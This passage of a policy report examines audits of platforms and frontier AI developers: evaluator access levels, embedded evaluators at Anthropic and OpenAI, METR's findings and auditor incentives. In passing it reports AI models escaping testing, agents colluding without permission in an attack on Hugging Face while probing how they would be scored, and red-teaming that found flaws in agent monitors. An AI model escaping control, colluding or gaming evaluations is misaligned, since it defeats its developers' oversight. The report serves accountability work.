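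It is harder to show that auditors changed. FTI reached the same verdict on Pornhub in the third round as it had the year before. FTI had also found X's protection of minors insufficient in 2024, long before the guidelines existed. The guidelines probably made it easier for FTI to reject Pornhub's arguments against age verification, but FTI had already been critical without them.

A better test is whether auditors who used to accept weak age checks now reject them. Stripchat's auditor is the obvious one to check, since it passed the site on every duty in the second round. That round came too early to show any effect from the guidelines. BDO's audit of X, for example, covered the period up to 30 June 2025, just before the guidelines came out.

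The audit rules could also weaken the effect of any guidelines. Recital 16 lists Commission guidance among the sources an auditor can use for comments on a platform's benchmarks. A cautious auditor could take this to mean that a platform should pass with comments if it meets its own benchmark but falls short of the guidelines. The guidelines would then clarify the duties without changing many verdicts.

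### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by how precise the duty was and by the type of auditor. "Critical" refers to FTI, which judged duties that were under investigation, and "deferential" to the ECG members, which generally did not.

| | Critical auditor | Deferential auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairly precise duty** | Found that one of X's recommender systems had lacked a version without profiling; passed X's advertising repository; accepted hashtags for influencer disclosure | Found errors in most transparency reports; passed seven platforms on influencer disclosure; did not report the disappearing setting at Facebook; gave no opinion on X's repository |
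| **Vague duty** | Faulted X's risk assessment and mitigation; found Pornhub non-compliant on minors twice | Passed most risk assessments, largely on procedure; accepted self-declared age at Meta; gave no opinion on risk at platforms under investigation |

In the table, the two types of auditor differ sharply on vague duties, but both have a mixed record on precise ones. Neither vagueness nor the auditor's attitude can explain this pattern alone. Most likely, vague duties gave auditors a lot of discretion, and the design of the audits encouraged most of them to use it in the platform's favour. On precise duties, the result depended more on whether anyone ran a proper test.

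The table covers too few cases to show how much each cause contributed. The critical column contains one firm, FTI, and two clients. Both clients may have been unusually bad at complying, which would make any auditor look strict. The labels are also partly circular, because FTI is classed as critical partly because of conclusions that the table is supposed to explain. KPMG doesn't fit its column perfectly, since it gave TikTok negative conclusions when it lacked evidence about recommender settings.

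The cases also provide little evidence about which incentives matter. Platforms chose and paid FTI just as they did EY, so that arrangement alone cannot explain the firms' different behavior. FTI's professional standards may be part of the reason. Most auditors worked under ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance work, while FTI used standards for auditing information systems. In the report that X published, FTI defines reasonable assurance as a level of comfort that is short of a guarantee but adequate for the likely benefits. A firm with such a relaxed definition might find it easier to reach a conclusion about whether a platform met a vague duty.

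However, a few cases are enough to reject some strong claims. FTI reached critical and specific conclusions on vague duties in its work on X and Pornhub, so vagueness does not rule out such conclusions. Nor does a precise duty guarantee a conclusion, since BDO gave none on X's advertising repository.

### What this implies for AI duties

The duties of AI providers are at least as open-ended as those of platforms, since Article 55 of the AI Act does not set an acceptable level of risk.

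If vague duties were the main cause of the weak platform audits, lawmakers should wait for technical standards before requiring auditors to judge whether a model is safe enough. Until then, they could require audits of narrower questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised and reported incidents on time. The drawback is the delay. The guidelines on minors came out almost two years after the first audit period began, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time. Guidance on testing them would also need frequent updates.

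If the audits were weak mainly because of their design, waiting for guidance would achieve little, and lawmakers could require audits now under better rules. They could make the auditor explain what each duty requires and why the company's benchmark meets it. They could also bar the auditor from passing a company whose benchmark is inadequate, even if the company meets it.

The cases suggest that AI audits would need both clearer duties and better rules, and that letting companies define the terms would do more damage than it did under the DSA. An auditor could apply Holznagel's argument to Article 55 and treat the law, rather than the company's benchmark, as the standard. That argument mostly fails in Illinois, because the law there makes the developer's own framework the main thing to audit.

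Disclaimers could soon be a problem, because the AI Office may soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes from testing. If the EU had compulsory audits and the auditors followed the ECG's advice, they might give no opinion on how those two companies contain their models. A law could address this by requiring auditors to run their tests and publish the results even when they withhold a verdict. Accountants already do something similar in "agreed-upon procedures" engagements, where they report their findings and leave the conclusion to the reader.

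## How much access AI companies give outside evaluators without a legal duty

Lawmakers would have little need to mandate outside checks if AI companies gave good evaluators enough access and acted on the findings. Until the summer of 2026, access was mostly shallow, and there was little public evidence that companies acted on the results. Access has improved quickly since September. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outsiders work inside their offices, and six companies have told the White House they will each hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

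### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they get. The paper combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can find | When it might be enough |
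|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only ("black-box"), with minimal information | Obvious dangerous capabilities and basic weaknesses | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also some internal data and the ability to retrain the model ("grey-box"), with substantial information | Hidden capabilities and more precise estimates of rare behaviour | A significant jump in capabilities |
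| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings ("white-box"), with comprehensive information | Dangerous behaviour that questioning can miss entirely | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe these levels match the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. (The access levels are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.)

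Black-box access can give evaluators much more than a customer gets. They may read the model's written reasoning, try versions from different points in training, switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or use a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on how well they choose them.

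Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. Suppose a dangerous answer would begin with four particular tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 5%, 10%, 4% and 5%. The chance that it writes all four is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.05, or one in 100,000. An evaluator with grey-box access can see these probabilities and calculate this from a single run. By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees only finished answers would need about 300,000 answers without that opening to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. However, the calculation covers only that exact wording, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways.

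With white-box access, evaluators can also alter the model's internal calculations as it runs, calculate which changes would best defeat its safeguards, and look for internal signs of lying. This may help with models that can tell when they are being tested, because that recognition could show up in their internal state even when their written reasoning doesn't mention it.

Information from the company, such as its own test results, can matter as much as access to the model. In one case of minimal disclosure, OpenAI told the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. With comprehensive disclosure, an evaluator would get the full reports and transcripts and could check that claim itself.

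Time often limits outside evaluators more than anything else. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

The security risks grow with the level of access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and full access to its internals might let someone reconstruct its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks through remote or on-site access and accounts that expire automatically. Attackers also target evaluators themselves. METR reported two security incidents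 in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

### Testing before the pledges

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies handled outside testing of a leading model before release. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers. The figure for Anthropic's testing time comes from Charnock and colleagues.

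| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest testing time | Evaluators' right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions to early versions | About a week | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version, no filters | Two to three weeks | After company review, or freely for separate tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
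| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version, no filters | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version, no filters | No figure | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None reported | None reported | None reported |

All the access that the eight companies reported was what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. None of the companies reported letting an evaluator see a model's internal data or retrain it before release. xAI reported the longest testing time but did not name its evaluators, so the claim is hard to check.

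Outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI had already deployed it widely inside the company, so their tests could inform the public release but not the internal one. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of the evaluators' reports went into its own safety report.

### Whether companies acted on the findings

An evaluation does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper (who also co-wrote the paper on access levels) and three colleagues, is the largest attempt to check. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in steps:

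1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks.
3. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
4. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

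A company's response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. Only 25 findings received such a response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often companies did nothing specific. A company might have fixed a weakness quietly, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention to older versions, or without saying who found it. Neither the study nor the public can distinguish these cases from neglect.

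The DSA requires platforms to reply publicly to an auditor's recommendations, which is an easy way to address this problem. The requirement doesn't guarantee change, since X refused FTI's recommendations, but the public could at least see that X had refused and why.

An outside review can also be useful without leading to a new safeguard. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It considered the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to publish a corrected report and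 prepared an updated review to go with it. A corrected report would give readers a more accurate account of the risk, but it probably wouldn't count as a response under the Belfer Center's criteria.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

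Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should be embedded in AI companies because many dangers arise long before a model is released. A model could escape control or tamper with its successor while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually see, and Apollo argues that testing only that version could not have caught it.

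Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December:

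- By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor has examined anything.

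### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Six people on site; METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Attack models to find weaknesses, assess alignment, test safeguards | Anthropic pays; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
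| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; conclusions for OpenAI and the public |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
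| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets about its training and computing power. Evaluators can instead see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio, which has tested other companies' models for biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

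METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and has access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

Accenture, the consulting firm, is a less obvious choice of embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI among its strengths. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude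 Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs, which can include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. In the first phase, they focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models or using them internally.

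Most of what is public about publication rights at OpenAI comes from the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how it worked and what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce, the nonprofit lab that tested how models respond to different users, also set out its working conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

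The most restrictive term that Apollo has disclosed covers what OpenAI staff tell Apollo's evaluators. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block the use of staff accounts that nobody can verify elsewhere, and talking to staff is often the quickest way to learn what the documents leave out.

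### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, before Anthropic and OpenAI had settled most of these terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares the letter's five conditions with what the two companies have agreed to.

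| Minimum condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership ties or other significant business between evaluator and company | Doubtful for Accenture, a major customer | Protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods; doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met | Met |
| Public findings and evidence, with redactions only for narrow reasons | Partly met; Anthropic decides what is sensitive | Partly met; formal confirmation needed for some staff accounts |
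| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Doubtful for Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly | Protocols cover disputes, but OpenAI need not renew the short pilots |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Largely met for METR | Not met; access depends on the agreed scope |

The last row matters most for the argument about a mandate. METR works at both companies, but it has much broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where its first assessment covers one training run. Since the evaluator is the same, its competence can't explain the difference. Each company decided how much access to give, and a company with something to hide would presumably give less.

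The forum doesn't expect embedded evaluators to provide all the oversight companies need. Its letter also calls on companies to be more open with the public and to give independent researchers broader access.

### What METR found

METR has the longest public record of this kind of work, much of it from before the September pledges. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Reviewing written policies would not have revealed these weaknesses, which the companies had a clear interest in learning about.

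In August, METR published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on a message board without permission, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Investigators could hardly have learned this by testing the finished model, because the finding depended on what the agents wrote and did at the time.

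Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a less certain estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

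A speed-up of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement was technically accurate on that measure, but it was misleading because a reader would probably have imagined a much lower figure. Only someone with access to the private version could have pointed this out.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

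Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might make the problem worse. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader scope than the fixed categories it announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

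METR answered the main question but could show readers little of the evidence, whereas EY's audit of YouTube had detailed procedures but gave no assurance on the algorithms. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Under the DSA, the Commission at least receives the full audit report. No regulator has that role in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, though the AI Office could use its own powers to ask Anthropic for information.

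Redactions are not always this heavy. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because methods for speeding up research are valuable to competitors.

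It is unclear whether METR's November findings changed anything. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not cite it as a reason.

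### Whether voluntary access is enough

OpenAI's critics mainly object that the company has delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his promise of "employee level" access with a much more restrictive pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment, although they may well meet the weaker one in the White House accord. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

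It is early to judge OpenAI, which has had only a few months and could expand its pilot. Its narrow assessments may produce clearer answers than a vague right of access would. Apollo has four specific claims to test, including whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. But OpenAI helps decide which subjects evaluators can examine, and an evaluator limited to those subjects might never see the most important problem.

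Gyges makes the more basic objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Doing so openly would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a company could more easily let an agreement lapse, narrow the next assessment or redact more. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough or has enough staff.

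Events since September show that companies can expand evaluators' access faster than legislators usually act. Within about a year, Anthropic went from giving some evaluators a week to ask questions to giving six people workspace and internal tools. A mandate written in 2025 with a fixed list of access rights might have required much less access than METR has now.

However, the companies acted under pressure. The summer's incidents had embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, Illinois had just passed its audit law, and the White House was pressing for commitments. Companies may reduce access once this pressure eases. The best evidence for the voluntary approach would be a company that keeps its evaluators after a damaging report, without narrowing their access. OpenAI's pilots and METR's month-old disagreement with Anthropic are too recent to provide that evidence.

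The AI Office will take up many of these questions at its online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission has invited people who have carried out or proposed embedded evaluations to submit ideas, and offers the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions as one example. It asks, among other things:

- whether evaluators should see models that only the company's staff use, as well as incident records, and get advance notice of new training methods
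- how to widen an assessment that turns up something unexpected, and who should settle disputes about its scope
- whether a report should show what the provider has redacted and how that affects the conclusions
- whether individual evaluators should rotate, or wait before taking a job at the company

Even without a new law, providers could come under pressure to give outside evaluators more access, because Article 55 of the AI Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for the most dangerous models, a provider that offered outsiders only a week of questions would find it harder to argue that it had complied.

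## Who pays the auditor, and whether it changes the findings

Platforms choose and pay their own DSA auditors, AI developers will do the same under the Illinois law, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. An auditor in this position can lose income by criticising the client. Evidence from other fields suggests that this conflict of interest distorts findings, and that having someone else pay does little good if the client still chooses the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work.

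### A model of the auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor finds that a platform has broken an important duty. The auditor can report the breach or pass the platform anyway. If only money matters, the auditor loses by reporting it when

*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

- *q* is how much a negative opinion raises the chance of losing the client.
- *V* is the value of the future fees from that client, after the cost of doing the work.
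- *d* is the chance that someone shows a favourable opinion to be false.
- *P* is what the auditor would then lose in fines, damages and other business.

An auditor who has audited a platform four times can do so six more times under the DSA's ten-year limit. At a hypothetical profit of €500,000 per audit, the remaining audits are worth €3 million (*V*). If a negative opinion raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor is €900,000. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered and would then cost the auditor €10 million, its expected cost is €500,000. An honest negative opinion would therefore cost the auditor €400,000 more, on average, than a false pass.

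Each reform changes one term:

| Change | New value | Cost of a negative opinion | Expected cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | €900,000 | €500,000 |
| Five-year limit instead of ten (one audit left) | *V* = €0.5 million | €150,000 | €500,000 |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | *q* = 0 | €0 | €500,000 |
| A second team rechecks some of the work | *d* = 20% | €900,000 | €2 million |
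| Double the penalty | *P* = €20 million | €900,000 | €1 million |

A central fund that paid the auditor would change none of these numbers if the platform could still pick a different auditor next year.

Vague duties make the problem worse by lowering *d*, the chance of exposure, because it is hard to prove that an auditor was wrong to call a mitigation "reasonable". If *d* is only 1%, a false pass costs the auditor €100,000 on average, and an honest negative opinion is the more profitable choice only if it raises the chance of losing the client by less than about 3 percentage points.

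The model also helps explain why auditors withhold opinions during investigations. If a Commission investigation raises the chance of exposure to 30%, a false pass costs the auditor €3 million on average, while a negative opinion still costs €900,000. Withholding an opinion probably costs much less than either. An auditor assigned by a regulator would not fear losing the client, but might still withhold an opinion to avoid contradicting the Commission.

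Competition between auditors may not help, because a company choosing an auditor has little reason to prefer a strict one. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, quotes a comment that market incentives, if they have any effect, "likely tilt towards incentivizing lax audits".

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested these incentives on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an annual environmental audit from a firm they chose and paid. As safeguards, the rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably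 not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

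1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

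Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could check the accuracy of both groups of auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

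Under the old system, the repeat measurements showed about 44% of readings over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16%, hiding nearly two thirds of the violations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the soot and dust figures show that some auditors were still skewing their results.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

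The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit but often threatened to close those at ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

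### What carries over to platforms and AI

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody rechecked the work, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. Reported pollution jumped in the new system just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

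Pollution is also much easier to recheck than most of what a platform or AI auditor examines. The limit was a number, and a second team could take another sample from the same pipe. An auditor's count of late replies to user reports can be rechecked in a similar way, as can a model's score on a fixed set of tests. It is harder to recheck a conclusion that a platform has reasonably mitigated risks to elections, because two honest auditors could disagree about it.

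Better audits changed the plants' behaviour partly because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants at least once. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report, gives preliminary results from another part of the project, which doubled government inspections from two to four a year. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Although the plants weren't paying these inspectors, penalties were unlikely. An independent examiner is therefore not enough if a bad finding has few consequences.

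### Evidence from town halls and credit ratings

Italy has tested random assignment on a much larger scale. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who oversee their municipality's budget. A reform adopted in 2011 replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw as each auditor's three-year term expired. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that switched early with those that had not yet switched.

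After the switch, municipalities' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They collected over 20% more property tax, mainly by taxing previously untaxed property, and did not cut spending. The share of auditors who stayed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to under 1%.

The effect was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This fits the model, in which auditors with more future income at stake are more lenient. The Italian results also isolate the effect of how auditors are chosen better than the Gujarat results do, although the Italian reform set minimum experience requirements as well. But the study measures budgets rather than the accuracy of audit reports, and these auditors advise municipalities as well as check them.

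Credit rating agencies are a closer match for audit firms, since the companies they rate often pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of these agencies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that its surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team. Accuracy can therefore differ a lot even when the source of the agency's income is the same, so separating the people who judge a client from those who sell to it may help even if the client still pays.

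The best-known failure in financial auditing is Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions in consulting fees from the company. They add that research on financial audits finds a systematic bias towards results that management likes. US lawmakers responded to Enron by restricting the other services an auditor can sell to a client and creating a body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also called for a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but lawmakers did not adopt it, and companies went on hiring their own auditors.

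Concern for reputation can counter an auditor's incentive to please the client who pays. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even under Gujarat's old system. They also think that a market with only a few large audit firms may encourage better work, because each firm has more to lose from a scandal. This may apply to EY, Deloitte and KPMG, but Duflo and colleagues add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

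### Fee limits and rotation

Besides the ten-year limit, Article 37 of the DSA bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result and from selling the platform related services in the 12 months before and after an audit. In the model, if the auditor could also earn €500,000 a year from consulting for the platform without the ban on related services, *V* would double and a negative opinion would cost the auditor €1.8 million.

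The ten-year limit is too long to do much to keep auditors honest. With the numbers above, honesty pays only when an auditor has three or fewer audits left with the client after the current one, so a ten-year limit leaves the first six audits at risk, while a five-year limit would leave only the first.

Gujarat's old system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant to three years, and it still produced widespread false reports. A firm that lost one plant to rotation could win another by being known as lenient. The same could happen with platforms, because a few companies own many of the audited services. Google alone owns five, so a firm that upset Google over one of them might lose work on all of them.

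Article 37 also doesn't stop a platform from changing auditors after a single critical report, as X did. A law could require a fixed term of, say, four years and let the platform dismiss its auditor early only with the regulator's consent. The auditor then wouldn't have to worry about losing the work until the term was nearly over, or even then if the law also banned a second term. The main weakness of short terms is that each new auditor has to learn a complicated company. An AI company might also have used every qualified auditor within a few years.

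### Assignment by a regulator

If a regulator assigned the auditors, companies would lose their main way to punish a critical one. The company could still pay the fee, as long as it couldn't negotiate or withhold it. The fee would have to be high enough to cover proper work, because otherwise even an honest auditor would have to skip some of it.

Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, all measuring the same pollutants. A random draw among AI evaluators could send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's hacking skills. According to a later summary of the Italian study, the benefits rose with the auditor's expertise, which Vannutelli sees as a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having enough information. A regulator could reduce the risk of a mismatch by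 drawing at random from a list of specialists for each subject and assigning them for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business.

An assigned auditor, such as a large accounting firm, might also go easy on a platform in the hope of winning a consulting contract from it once the 12-month ban ends. Auditors who depend on the regulator for work may avoid findings that embarrass it, such as evidence that it ignored earlier warnings.

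Companies may also lobby to choose their own auditors again. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees, even though selecting auditors at random had improved public finances.

### A levy like the DSA supervisory fee

A regulator that assigns auditors could also pay them from a compulsory levy. The DSA already has such a levy, but it funds the Commission's supervision, not the audits. In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million in fees to cover its 2026 costs, and every provider paid on time (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

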